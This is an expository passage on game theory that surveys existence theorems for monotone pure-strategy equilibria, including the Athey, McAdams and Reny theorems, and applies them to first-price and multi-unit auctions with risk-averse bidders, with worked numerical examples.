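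If Y = 0, the rivals never bid more than 3, so a bid of 3 is certain to win. If Y = 1, they bid either at most 1 or exactly 7. Bidder 1 would lose money by beating a bid of 7, and any bid between 1 and 7 wins no more often than a bid of 1. Bidder 1's best bid therefore falls from 3 to 1 when its type rises from (1, 0) to (1, 1). This equilibrium is the only one because bidders 2 and 3 must bid their values. The strategies are pure, so the example shows that monotonicity can fail even when a pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

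Y is not affiliated with the rivals' bid, even though the rivals' strategies are monotone and all the types are affiliated. Affiliation would require a higher Y to make a bid between 2 and 3 more likely relative to a bid between 0 and 1. The two ranges are equally likely when Y = 0, but the rivals never bid between 2 and 3 when Y = 1. This cannot happen with one-dimensional types, because each rival's bid is then a nondecreasing function of a single affiliated variable, and such functions preserve affiliation. A bid that depends on two variables may not preserve affiliation, even if it rises with both.

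The example does not quite prove that Theorem 2.1 fails with two dimensions. Some of its variables are discrete, and bidders 2 and 3 have identical information, so there is no joint density as the theorem requires. Slightly perturbed versions of the example satisfy the theorem's other assumptions, and Reny and Zamir conjectured that none of these versions has a monotone equilibrium.

Fang and Morris (2006), in *Multidimensional private value auctions*, give an informal argument that supports the same conclusion. In their model, each of two bidders knows their own value and has noisy information about the rival's. Suppose that a bidder with value 10 expects the rival to bid either m or m + 4, with equal probability, and that m is higher when the bidder's information suggests a higher rival value. Bidding just above m + 4 gives an expected payoff of about 6 − m, while bidding just above m gives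 about 5 − m/2. At m = 1 the bidder prefers to beat both possible bids and bids slightly more than 5. At m = 3 the bidder prefers to beat only the lower one, and the bid drops to slightly more than 3. Here, too, the bidder's information is not affiliated with the rival's bid, because a rise in m makes some high bids less likely.

Fang and Morris doubt that any natural assumption about the bidders' information would rule out such drops. In a version of their model with two possible values, they prove that the first-price auction generally has no equilibrium if one bidder's information about the rival is more accurate than the other's. But that example is discrete, and their argument for continuous types shows only that a best reply to some monotone strategy can fall. A monotone equilibrium could still exist, because bidders need not play such a strategy in equilibrium. No later work appears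 to have proved or refuted Reny and Zamir's conjecture.

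## Weaker conditions and multidimensional types and actions

A firm's action is a vector if it chooses both a price and an advertising budget, and its type is a vector if it knows both its own costs and something about demand. In the example of bidders who spy on one another, the best bid fell as a two-component type rose, but monotone equilibria can still exist when types and actions are vectors. McAdams extended Athey's theorem to this case in 2003. Reny then proved a more general theorem by a different method. His method also shows that an existence proof needs little of the single-crossing condition (SCC).

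### Actions that are only partly ordered

Vectors are usually compared component by component. The vector (3, 2) is above (2, 1), but (3, 1) and (2, 2) are not comparable because each is larger in one component. A monotone strategy must not lower any component of the action when the type rises. Monotonicity does not directly restrict how the actions at two incomparable types relate to each other.

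The join of two vectors, written a ∨ a′, is the smallest vector above both, and the meet, a ∧ a′, is the largest vector below both. The join of (3, 1) and (2, 2) is (3, 2), and their meet is (2, 1). A lattice is a set in which every two elements have both a join and a meet. If a firm chooses a capacity and an output no greater than its capacity, its possible choices form a lattice. A semilattice, as Reny uses the word, needs only joins. The pairs of numbers whose sum is at least 1 form a semilattice but not a lattice, because no pair in the set is below both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

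When actions are numbers, the larger of two optimal actions is optimal because it is one of the two. But the join of two optimal vectors, their componentwise maximum, can be a third vector that is not optimal. Suppose a shop earns 3 if it advertises only on the radio or only in the newspaper, 2 if it does both and 0 if it does neither. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are optimal, but their join (1, 1) is not.

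A condition called quasisupermodularity excludes such cases. A payoff function h is quasisupermodular if, for any two actions a and a′,

- h(a) ≥ h(a ∧ a′) implies h(a ∨ a′) ≥ h(a′), and
- h(a) > h(a ∧ a′) implies h(a ∨ a′) > h(a′).

In words, if raising some components is worthwhile when the others are low, it is also worthwhile when they are high. If a and a′ are both optimal, then h(a) ≥ h(a ∧ a′), so by the first line the join is at least as good as a′ and therefore optimal.

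Supermodularity is stronger than quasisupermodularity because it requires that the gain from raising one component not shrink when the other rises. Let the payoffs be 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1), −½ at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). Raising the second component gains 1 when the first is low and ½ when it is high. The gain shrinks but stays positive, so the payoff is quasisupermodular but not supermodular. Both properties hold automatically when actions are one-dimensional, so Athey did not need to assume them.

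### McAdams's theorem

McAdams (2003) proved in *Isotone equilibrium in games of incomplete information* that a monotone equilibrium exists if, whenever the other players use monotone strategies, each player's interim payoff is quasisupermodular in the player's own action and has the single-crossing property in own action and type. Each action set must be a sublattice of Euclidean space, so it contains the componentwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Types are vectors with a joint density positive everywhere. If an action set is a continuum, payoffs must also be continuous in actions.

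Supermodular and log-supermodular games with affiliated types meet both conditions. With independent types, it is enough that, for every list of types, each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and has increasing differences in own action and type. McAdams used the theorem to give the first proof that a uniform-price auction has a pure equilibrium when bidders want several units, values are interdependent and types are independent.

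Like Athey, McAdams needed sets of monotone best replies to be convex. When types are vectors, boundaries can describe a monotone strategy in place of jump points. Suppose a type has two components, t₁ and t₂, and there are two actions. For each t₂, a monotone strategy has a lowest t₁ at which the player takes the higher action, and this boundary never rises with t₂. The average of two such boundaries also never rises with t₂. If both boundaries are optimal, every type between them is indifferent between the two actions, so the average is optimal too.

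When actions are vectors, each level of each component has its own boundary. For example, if a firm's output cannot exceed its capacity, then as its type increases, its capacity must reach 2 no later than its output does. Averaging the boundaries preserves this ordering. Because the boundaries are functions rather than short lists of numbers, McAdams used Glicksberg's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces.

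An example from Reny shows why the sublattice assumption matters here. A player has types in [0, 1] and four actions, (1, 0), (½, ½), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two of the first three are comparable, and all three are below (1, 1). A monotone strategy therefore uses one of the three for low types and may switch to (1, 1) at some cutoff. These strategies form three line segments that meet at one point, the strategy of always playing (1, 1). No convex set has this shape, so neither Kakutani's nor Glicksberg's theorem applies directly, however one describes the strategies.

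### From convex to contractible sets

Reny's proof uses contractibility instead of convexity. A set is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a single point without leaving the set. Every convex set is contractible, because all its points can move to a chosen one along straight lines. A plus sign is contractible but not convex. A circle is not contractible, and its hole is a problem for fixed-point theorems because rotating the circle by a quarter turn is continuous but moves every point.

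Sets of monotone best replies are contractible because a pure strategy is a best reply exactly when it picks a best action for almost every type. A strategy that follows one best reply for some types and another for the rest is therefore also a best reply.

Take types in [0, 1] and one-dimensional actions, and let s̄ be the largest monotone best reply, which is at least as high as any other at every type. For any monotone best reply s and any number τ between 0 and 1, define a new strategy by

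h(τ, s)(t) = s̄(t) if t ≥ 1 − τ, and s(t) otherwise.

At τ = 0 this is s, except at type 1, and at τ = 1 it is s̄. In between, types above 1 − τ follow s̄ and the others follow s. Every type takes a best action. The strategy is also monotone, because it follows the lower of two monotone functions for low types and the higher one for high types.

In the earlier example with three bids, the jump points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) are both optimal, but their average is not, because bidders with types between 0.4 and 0.6 want to bid either low or high. Here s̄ has the jump points (0.2, 0.4). The contraction starts from (0.6, 0.8) and works as follows.

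| τ | Types that have switched to s̄ | Middle bid starts at | High bid starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | Above 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Above 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | All | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At τ = 0.5 nobody makes the middle bid, and types between 0.5 and 0.6 have switched directly from the low bid to the high bid, which are their two best bids. The path does not pass through the average, where these types would make the middle bid.

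The path is continuous when distance between strategies is the average difference between their actions, because a small increase in τ changes the actions of only a small fraction of types. This requires an atomless type distribution, since the distance would jump when a type with positive probability changed its action.

### Reny's theorem

Reny replaces Kakutani's theorem with one that Eilenberg and Montgomery proved in 1946. In the form Reny uses, a rule assigns to each point of a compact metric space X a nonempty, contractible subset of X. If X is an "absolute retract" and the rule has a closed graph, so that limits of best replies are best replies to the limit, then some point belongs to the set assigned to it. A space X is an absolute retract if, whenever it is a closed subset of a larger metric space, some continuous map takes the larger space onto X and leaves every point of X in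 place. The three segments joined at a point have this property, as do all closed convex sets in Euclidean space. Reny proves that sets of monotone strategies have it too, so users of the theorem don't have to check it.

The main result, Theorem 4.1, has six background conditions for each player.

- **G.1.** The order on types is measurable, so probabilities of events such as "this type is above that one" make sense.
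- **G.2.** The player's types are atomless.
- **G.3.** There is a countable list of types such that every set of types with positive probability contains two types with a member of the list between them.
- **G.4.** The actions form a compact metric space and a semilattice, and limits preserve the order.
- **G.5.** Either the action set and its order are convex, in a space where small convex neighbourhoods exist, or the join of any collection of actions close to a given action is also close to it.
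- **G.6.** Payoffs are bounded, measurable, and continuous in actions.

Suppose also that, whenever the other players use monotone strategies, each player's set of monotone best replies is nonempty and join-closed. Then the game has a monotone equilibrium. A set of strategies is join-closed if, for any two strategies in the set, it also contains the strategy that assigns to each type the join of their actions.

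Conditions G.1 to G.5 are easier to meet than they look. G.1 to G.3 hold if each player's type is a vector with a density on a box and types are ordered componentwise. G.4 and G.5 hold if the action set is a compact subset of Euclidean space that contains the componentwise maximum of any two actions.

G.3 plays the same role as the rational numbers in the proof of Helly's theorem, where the bids of nearby rational types determined the bid of any type between them. It fails if, for example, all types lie on a downward-sloping line in the unit square. No two types are then comparable, so every strategy is monotone, and a sequence of strategies that switch back and forth ever faster need not have a convergent subsequence.

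The conditions put few restrictions on how the players' types depend on each other. G.2 and G.3 hold even when two players always have the same type, drawn uniformly from [0, 1], although Milgrom and Weber's theorem on mixed equilibria excludes perfect correlation. Types and actions can also be infinite-dimensional, as when a bidder for shares submits a demand curve. With vector types, the contraction can use the average of the components in place of t, so that types whose average is above a moving threshold switch to s̄.

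G.6 still requires continuity, so an auction with a continuum of bids needs a grid and a limit, as before.

### What single crossing is for

Reny gives three sufficient conditions for the requirement on best replies, each more general than the one before. All three concern a player whose rivals use monotone strategies.

1. The player's actions form a lattice, and the interim payoff is weakly quasisupermodular and satisfies weak single crossing. "Weak" means that only the first line of each definition has to hold, the one with "at least as good". Athey's weak form of single crossing, in which a strictly positive gain may fall to zero, is weaker still.
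2. Every type has a best action, and if a is best for a type t and a′ is best for a type t′ at or above t, then a ∨ a′ is best for t′.
3. The set of monotone best replies is nonempty and join-closed.

The second condition follows from the first. For type t, a is at least as good as a ∧ a′, so by weak quasisupermodularity a ∨ a′ is at least as good as a′. By weak single crossing, the same holds for t′. Since a′ is best for t′, a ∨ a′ is also best for t′.

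The second condition implies the third because each type has a largest best action. If t′ is a higher type than t, the join of their largest best actions is best for t′, so it cannot exceed the largest best action of t′. The largest best action therefore never falls as the type rises, so choosing it for every type is a monotone best reply. This argument uses only half of the strong set order, which also requires the meet to be best for the lower type.

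The example with three bids satisfies only the third condition. The middle bid is best for type 0.3 and the low bid is best for type 0.5, but the middle bid, the larger of the two, is not best for type 0.5. Monotone best replies still exist, and any set of one-dimensional actions is join-closed.

Single crossing therefore serves only to ensure that each player has a monotone best reply in an existence proof. Athey and McAdams also used it to make sets of best replies convex, but Reny's method makes this use unnecessary. In a game with finitely many one-dimensional actions and atomless types, it is enough to find one monotone best reply to each list of monotone strategies. Reny and Zamir's first-price auction with separate bid grids is such a game, although weak single crossing can fail there.

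For vectors of actions, a calculus test is often the quickest. If actions form a compact sublattice, payoffs are continuous and the interim payoff V is smooth, it suffices that

∂²V/∂aⱼ∂aₖ ≥ 0 and ∂²V/∂aⱼ∂tₗ ≥ 0

for all pairs of different action components and all pairs of an action component and a type component, whenever the rivals use monotone strategies. The derivatives involve only the player's own action and type. The test does not require a player to do more when rivals do more.

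### Choosing the order on types

Single crossing can hold under another order even when it fails under the componentwise order. Reny's theorem lets the analyst choose the order, and a good choice also solves a problem with risk-averse bidders in multi-unit auctions.

Reny's example of price competition shows how to construct one. Each firm i knows its unit cost cᵢ, has some information xᵢ about demand, and chooses a price between 0 and 1. The firms fall into two groups. Within a group, products are substitutes and costs are affiliated, while costs in different groups are independent. Information about demand is independent of costs but may be correlated across firms in any way. Good news for one product may be bad news for another, so we have no reason to expect prices to rise with xᵢ.

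Prices tend to rise with cost. A firm with a higher cost loses less profit on each customer that a higher price drives away. It also expects rivals in its own group to have higher costs and charge more, which increases demand for its product and makes that demand less sensitive to price. At prices above cost, the marginal profit from raising the price therefore increases with cᵢ at no less than some minimum rate. The effect of xᵢ on marginal profit can be positive or negative, but it is bounded.

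Suppose marginal profit rises with cost at a rate of at least 0.5 and changes with xᵢ at a rate of at most 2 in size. If cost rises by 0.5 and xᵢ by 0.1, the first change raises marginal profit by at least 0.25 and the second lowers it by at most 0.2. So we can rank one type above another if its xᵢ is at least as high and exceeds the other's by no more than a fifth of the difference in cost. Writing types as (cost, xᵢ), this order puts (0.7, 0.6) above (0.2, 0.5), but (0.7, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.5) are not comparable. Higher types prefer higher prices, and Theorem 4.1 gives an equilibrium that is monotone in the new order. For fixed information about demand, a firm with a higher cost never charges less.

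Comparing only types with the same xᵢ would violate G.3, because a countable list of types contains only countably many values of xᵢ. Prices could then alternate between high and low ever faster as xᵢ changes. The new order prevents this, because a price that falls sharply after a small increase in xᵢ would have to return to at least its original level at a slightly higher cost. Comparing fewer pairs of types makes single crossing easier to satisfy, but it also makes monotonicity a weaker prediction, and with too few comparisons the proof fails.

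An indirect proof would not work here either. Milgrom and Weber's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but we cannot use strict single crossing in cost to show that it is pure. Single crossing holds only against rivals whose prices rise with their costs, and in a mixed equilibrium their prices need not do so.

### Types with atoms

If a type has positive probability, a pure equilibrium may not exist, as in some auctions with discrete values. Reny shows that the theorem still gives an equilibrium in monotone mixed strategies. In such a strategy, every action a higher type may take is at least as high as every action a lower type may take, and the actions over which a single type randomises are ordered.

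The proof gives each player whose type is an atom an extra number that is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1] and does not affect payoffs. The new types are atomless and are ordered by the original type, then by the extra number. If monotone best replies exist against monotone mixed strategies, Theorem 4.1 gives a pure equilibrium of the enlarged game. In the original game, this is a mixed equilibrium in which players randomise only at atoms.

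In the earlier auction with whole-number values from 0 to 4, bidders with value 4 bid either 2 or 3, depending on whether their extra number is above or below a cutoff of about 0.24. The theorem does not apply to the grid auction with values (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0), where correlation leaves bidders without monotone best replies.

### Correlated types that share beliefs

Correlation causes difficulties because a player's type affects both the player's preferences and beliefs about others. De Castro (2012), in *Correlation of Types in Bayesian Games*, proposes modeling the two separately. The main condition, richness, is that every set of types with positive probability contains two types that have the same beliefs about the other players, with one type strictly above the other.

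Independent types satisfy richness, because all types of a player then have the same beliefs. So do "grid distributions", whose density is constant on each cell of a grid. With two players and a grid of four equal squares, for example, all types below ½ share one belief and all types above ½ share another. The uniform distribution on the triangle from the matching-pennies game violates richness, since no two types of a player have the same beliefs. If each type instead held a fixed default belief with a small probability, richness would hold. De Castro concludes that no finite amount of data could refute the condition.

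If payoffs are quasisupermodular and satisfy strict single crossing among types with the same beliefs, then under richness every best reply is pure, even against mixed strategies. Strict single crossing means that if a higher action is at least as good for one type, it is strictly better for every higher type. To see why the result holds, take one-dimensional actions and suppose that types with more than one best action had positive probability. For each of these types, pick a rational number strictly between two of its best actions. There are countably many rational numbers, so some number q is picked for a set of types with positive probability. By richness, this set contains two ordered types with the same beliefs. The lower type has a best action above q and the higher type has one below q, which contradicts strict single crossing.

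Any equilibrium of such a game must therefore be pure, so a theorem that proves a mixed equilibrium exists also proves that a pure one does. De Castro uses this to prove that pure equilibria exist in auctions for several units with private, correlated values. But these equilibria are monotone only among types with the same beliefs. With a grid distribution, bids may drop where one cell ends and the next begins, because beliefs change there. De Castro also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a symmetric first-price auction with a grid distribution to have an equilibrium that is monotone in the usual sense.

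### Strategic complements and dynamic games

Stronger results hold when each player wants to take a higher action if others do. *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Van Zandt and Vives, 2007) adds two assumptions. Each player's payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and all players' types, and a higher type makes higher rival types more likely, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. The game then has a greatest and a least equilibrium, both monotone. Affiliated types satisfy the second assumption, and the type distribution may have atoms.

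The proof is constructive. Suppose two firms decide whether to adopt a technology, and a firm of type t gains t − 0.9 plus half the probability that the other firm adopts. Types are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. If the other firm always adopts, types above 0.4 adopt. If the other firm adopts only above 0.4, the best threshold rises to 0.6. Repeating this step gives 0.7, then 0.75, and the thresholds approach 0.8. If the other firm never adopts, the best threshold is 0.9, and the same steps give 0.85, then 0.825, again approaching 0.8. The first sequence leads to the greatest equilibrium and the second to the least, and here they coincide.

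Reny calls the existence result of Van Zandt and Vives perhaps the strongest possible for games with strategic complements. The result does not cover first-price auctions, because they do not have strategic complements.

*Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (Su and Xu, 2025) uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, which applies when each round of best replies brings any two lists of strategies closer together by at least a fixed proportion. In the technology example, each round halves the distance between thresholds. Su and Xu assume that payoffs are smooth and strongly concave in a player's own action, and the same argument then proves that an equilibrium exists and is unique. They also prove a version for monotone strategies and bound how far the equilibrium moves when the distribution of types changes slightly. Auctions violate their assumptions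 because payoffs jump.

In dynamic games, players observe earlier actions and learn from them. An entrant who sees an established firm's low price may infer that the firm has low costs, but how much it should infer depends on the firm's strategy. Beliefs are therefore part of the equilibrium, whereas in a one-shot game they follow from the common prior. *On the existence of monotone pure-strategy perfect Bayesian equilibrium in games* (Mensch) extends Athey's and Reny's results to dynamic games with complementarities between actions and types, including games in which players can observe one another's past actions. The proof specifies players' beliefs after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if players followed their strategies, which turns the dynamic game into a static one.

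### When every monotone equilibrium uses a dominated action

Athey's, McAdams's and Reny's theorems do not ensure that the equilibrium is sensible. An action is weakly dominated if some other action, or a lottery over actions, is never worse and sometimes better. A game constructed by He and colleagues satisfies the conditions of all three theorems, but every monotone equilibrium of the game uses weakly dominated actions.

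Each of the two players chooses a pair of numbers, each either 0 or 1. Types are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and they do not affect payoffs. Player 2 has two undominated actions, (0, 0) and (0, 1), and cares only about the first component of player 1's action.

| Player 1's action | Player 1's payoff if player 2 plays (0, 0) | Player 1's payoff if player 2 plays (0, 1) | Player 2's better reply |
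|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −7 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 7 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

An even lottery over (0, 1) and (1, 0) earns the same as (0, 0) or (1, 1) in both columns, and strictly more if player 2 plays (1, 0). So (0, 0) and (1, 1) are weakly dominated for player 1. The two remaining actions are not comparable, so a monotone strategy can use only one of them. If player 1 always plays (0, 1), player 2 replies with (0, 1), but then player 1's best reply is (1, 0). If player 1 always plays (1, 0), player 2 replies with (0, 0), but then player 1's best reply is (0, 1). Hence no monotone equilibrium in undominated actions exists.

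In one monotone equilibrium, player 1 plays (0, 0) below type 4/5 and (1, 1) above it, and player 2 plays (0, 0) below type 7/8 and (0, 1) above it. All four of player 1's actions then earn 7/8. Player 1 uses (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are dominated, only because they are comparable.

The trouble arises because player 1's payoff is quasisupermodular but not supermodular. Player 1's payoffs against player 2's action (1, 0) are the 0, 1, −½ and 0 used above to distinguish the two properties. He and colleagues prove that if interim payoffs are supermodular in a player's own action and have increasing differences in own action and type, a finite-action game has a monotone equilibrium that uses no weakly dominated actions and is robust to small mistakes. Supermodular games with affiliated types meet both conditions.

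## Auctions for several units

In auctions of Treasury bills, radio spectrum and electricity, one bidder can trade many units. A bid is then a list of prices, one for each unit, and no price may exceed the one before it. In the uniform-price auctions below, every unit sells at the highest losing bid unless stated otherwise.

In a uniform-price auction, a bidder's own bid for a second unit can be the highest losing bid and so set the price of the first. Suppose a bidder values each of two units at 10 and the only rival bids 6 for one unit. Bidding above 6 for the second unit wins both at 6 each, for a profit of 8, while bidding 0 for it wins one unit for free, for a profit of 10. *Multi-unit auctions with uniform prices* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn, 1998) finds that bidders frequently underbid for their second unit in equilibrium and pay very low prices. *Modifying the Uniform-Price Auction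 to Eliminate 'Collusive-Seeming Equilibria'* (McAdams, 2002) shows that such low-price equilibria disappear if the auctioneer splits a small amount of cash among rationed bidders.

Ausubel, Cramton, Pycia and colleagues show in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014) that bidders shade their bids by different amounts on different units, which generally makes the allocation inefficient in both uniform-price and pay-your-bid auctions. Equilibrium bids rarely have a simple formula, so in most cases one needs an existence theorem. *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule* (2020) describes an exception. If winners pay the lowest winning bid and total demand is within a certain limit, the only equilibrium has the same bids as a first-price auction for one unit.

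### Risk-neutral bidders with independent types

McAdams applied the theorem for vector actions to the uniform-price auction. This auction satisfies single crossing and quasisupermodularity when bids lie on a grid, bidders are risk-neutral and types are independent. Values may be interdependent, and a bidder may care how many units each rival gets.

Single crossing is the easier part to prove. A bidder who raises any of their unit bids never wins fewer units, and no one else wins more. McAdams assumes that such a change in the allocation is worth more to a bidder with a higher type. The change in payment does not depend on the type, so the gain from the higher bid rises with the type. Because types are independent, this also holds on average over the rivals' bids, whatever strategies the rivals use.

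Two bids that are not comparable, such as (5, 1) and (3, 2), illustrate why the payoff is quasisupermodular. If two units are for sale and a single rival bids 4 for one of them, (5, 1) wins one unit at a price of 1, and (3, 2) wins one unit at 2. Their componentwise maximum, (5, 2), wins one unit at 2, and their minimum, (3, 1), wins one unit at 1. The maximum and minimum therefore produce the same two outcomes as the original bids. McAdams proved that this always holds once the order in which tied bidders are served is fixed. The payoffs from the maximum and minimum then add up to the same total as those from the original bids, so the payoff is modular, meaning that it satisfies the supermodularity condition with equality.

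The result depends on the tie-breaking rule. McAdams puts the bidders in a random order, and each in turn receives remaining units until their tied bids are filled or the units run out. Modularity fails if a lottery instead gives every tied *unit bid* the same chance. Suppose two units are for sale, and two rivals bid 5 and 3 for one unit each. With any of the four bids in the table, a third bidder can win at most one unit, at a price of 3.

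| Third bidder's bid | Chance of winning, random order of bidders | Chance of winning, lottery among unit bids |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (4, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |

With a random order of bidders, raising the first bid from 3 to 4 adds 1/2 to the chance of winning, whatever the second bid is. In the lottery, a second bid of 3 counts as an extra ticket for the first unit. Raising the first bid from 3 to 4 therefore adds 1/2 if the second bid is 0 but only 1/3 if it is 3, so the payoff is no longer supermodular.

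This auction always has an equilibrium in which one bidder bids very high for every unit and all others bid zero, so an existence theorem could be trivial. He and colleagues exclude this case by proving that the auction has a monotone equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes and uses no weakly dominated bids.

*Monotone Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions* (McAdams 2006) extends the existence result to pay-your-bid auctions and to auctions in which sellers also bid, again with risk-neutral bidders and independent types. An early version also covers the Vickrey auction. The paper also shows that every mixed equilibrium has the same allocation and expected payments as some monotone equilibrium, so economists who study revenue or efficiency need to consider only monotone equilibria. The 2004 version states this second result for bidders who do not care what their rivals win.

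### How risk aversion breaks single crossing

A risk-averse bidder values an extra dollar less when already well off. If the first unit becomes more valuable, the second adds less utility, so the bidder has a reason to lower the second bid to pay less for the first. Reny identifies this as the reason single crossing fails under the componentwise order on types.

Suppose a bidder's utility is the square root of the surplus. If her second bid is high, she wins two units at 4 each. If it is low, she wins one unit at a price of 0 or 4, with equal probability.

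| Values of the two units | Utility from the high bid | Expected utility from the low bid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5.80 | 1.949 | 1.932 |
| 12 and 5.85 | 3.138 | 3.146 |

Both values are higher in the second row, but the bidder now prefers the low bid. In the first row, winning two units gives 0.54 more utility than winning one unit at 4, and 0.50 less than winning one unit for nothing. In the second row, the advantage falls to 0.31 and the disadvantage to 0.33, so the advantage shrinks by more.

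### An auction where a higher value means a lower bid

A monotone equilibrium can exist even when single crossing fails. But McAdams (2007), in *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions*, showed that bidders can bid strictly less for some units when every unit is worth strictly more to them. He and colleagues modified one of the examples as follows.

Two units are for sale. Bidder 1 wants both and values each at t₁, which is uniform on [3, 5]. Bidder 2 wants one unit and values it at t₂, which is independent of t₁ and uniform on [0, 2]. Bids are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the price is the lowest of the three unit bids. Bidder 2 is risk-neutral. Bidder 1's utility equals its surplus, capped at 4.5.

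Bidder 1 always wins at least one unit, because bidder 2 wants only one. The price is the lower of bidder 2's bid and bidder 1's second bid, so bidder 1's first bid does not matter. The table compares second bids of 0 and 3.

| Bidder 1's value per unit | Utility from bidding 0 | From bidding 3, if bidder 2 bids 1 | From bidding 3, if bidder 2 bids 2 | From bidding 3, if bidder 2 bids 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
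| 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

When bidder 1's value is above 4.5, a second bid of 0 always gives the maximum utility of 4.5, while any positive second bid sometimes gives less and is therefore weakly dominated. If bidder 1's strategy is monotone and avoids dominated bids, the second bid must also be 0 at all lower values.

Bidder 2 can now win a unit for nothing with any positive bid. The undominated bids that do so are 1 if bidder 2's value is below 1, and 1 or 2 if it is higher. But against these bids, bidder 1 with a value of 4 earns at least 4.25 on average with a second bid of 3, and only 4 with a second bid of 0. So there is no monotone equilibrium without weakly dominated bids.

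One equilibrium is not monotone. In it, bidder 2 bids 1 if its value is below 1 and bids 2 if its value is higher, and bidder 1's second bid is 3 for values below 4.5 and 0 for values above. There is also a monotone equilibrium, which He and colleagues found, where bidder 1 bids (1, 0) below a value of 3.5 and (3, 3) above it, and bidder 2 bids 1 below a value of 2/3 and 2 above it. Both bidders sometimes make dominated bids in the monotone equilibrium. For example, bidder 2 bids 2 for a unit worth 0.8.

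### Reny's order for risk-averse bidders

Reny's solution is to change what counts as a higher type. A bidder's type is now a list of values t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … ≥ tₘ, one for each of the m units, and all values and bids lie between 0 and 1. The bidder's surplus therefore lies between −m and m. Let

α = u′(−m)/u′(m) − 1,

where u is the bidder's utility function. The ratio compares the value of an extra dollar at the worst possible outcome with its value at the best. A type t′ ranks above t if t′₁ ≥ t₁ and, for every later unit k,

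t′ₖ − tₖ ≥ α[(t′₁ − t₁) + … + (t′ₖ₋₁ − tₖ₋₁)].

The value of each later unit must rise by at least α times the total rise in the values of the earlier units. For a risk-neutral bidder, α is zero and the condition reduces to the componentwise order.

Suppose there are two units and the bidder has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.1, so that u′(x) is proportional to e^(−0.1x). Then α = e^0.4 − 1, or about 0.49. If the first value rises by 0.10, the second must rise by at least about 0.049. The type (0.70, 0.45) therefore ranks above (0.60, 0.40), but (0.70, 0.44) does not. With three units, α is about 0.82. If the first value then rises by 0.10, the second must rise by at least 0.082 and the third by at least 0.15.

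Under the order, a higher type gains more utility from an additional unit. In the two-unit case, suppose the first value rises by 0.10 and the second by 0.05. The surplus from winning both units rises by 0.15, and each extra dollar adds at least u′(2) to utility. The surplus from winning one unit rises by 0.10, and each extra dollar adds at most u′(−2), which is about 1.49 times u′(2). The utility of winning two units therefore rises by at least 0.150 u′(2), and that of winning one by at most 0.149 u′(2). If a higher bid raises the price without winning more units, a richer bidder loses less utility, so the gain from the higher bid again rises with the type.

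Modularity still holds when bidders are risk-averse, because the maximum and minimum of two bids lead to the same pair of outcomes as the two bids themselves, regardless of how a bidder values those outcomes. Both conditions for existence therefore hold on a bid grid. With independent types and weakly risk-averse bidders, the uniform-price auction has an equilibrium that is monotone in the new order, even if values are interdependent.

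Reny also excludes the equilibrium in which one bidder deters the others from competing. With private values, no bid for a unit exceeds the unit's value rounded up to the next permitted bid. The rounding is needed because a bidder may do best to bid slightly above value. If only whole-dollar bids are allowed, for example, a bidder who values a unit at $2.90 may do best to bid $3, because that bid can win at a price of $2. The proof takes any monotone best reply and lowers every bid that exceeds the limit. The bidder then loses only units that could not have earned a profit, and the price of the others never rises. Reny and colleagues strengthen the result by finding an equilibrium that is both monotone in Reny's order and robust to small mistakes.

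The drawback is that monotonicity predicts less. If only a bidder's first value rises, the old and new types are not comparable, so the bidder may lower the second bid. If α exceeds 1, even an equal rise in all values does not count as a rise in type. In the example with utility capped at 4.5, extra dollars add no utility once the cap is reached, so α is not defined. If utility instead rose by 0.01 for each dollar above 4.5, α would be 99. Bidder 1's two values always rise together, so no two of that bidder's types would be comparable.

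The order can also be stricter than necessary. With two units, private values and constant absolute risk aversion a, single crossing holds even under the componentwise order. Utility can be written as u(x) = 1 − e^(−ax), so the expected utility from a bid is the chance of winning at least one unit, minus e^(−at₁) times a number that does not depend on t₁. A higher bid never lowers the chance of winning, so the gain from it has the form P + Ke^(−at₁), where P is not negative. If K is negative, the gain rises with t₁. Otherwise, the gain is never negative. The gain also never falls as t₂ rises. With three units, however, a higher bid might add a third unit in some cases and only raise the price of the first in others. A more valuable second unit then reduces the benefit of adding the third but not the cost of paying more for the first, so single crossing can fail.

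One could also keep the componentwise order and describe the two-unit type by t₁ and t₂ − αt₁. The possible pairs then form a triangle, so McAdams's theorem does not apply, because it requires each component to vary independently over an interval. Reny's theorem does not require this.

### Pay-your-bid auctions

In a pay-your-bid auction with two units and private values, let P₁(b₁) be the chance of winning at least one unit and P₂(b₂) the chance of winning both. The random order of bidders matters here too, since it makes each chance depend only on the bid for that unit. With u(0) = 0, the expected utility is

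P₁(b₁) u(t₁ − b₁) + P₂(b₂)[u(t₁ − b₁ + t₂ − b₂) − u(t₁ − b₁)].

For a risk-neutral bidder, the expected payoff reduces to P₁(b₁)(t₁ − b₁) + P₂(b₂)(t₂ − b₂), so the two bids do not affect each other. For a risk-averse bidder, a higher first bid leaves less surplus from the first unit, which makes surplus from the second more valuable. This is a reason to raise the first bid, but raising the second bid until the second unit brings no surplus removes that reason.

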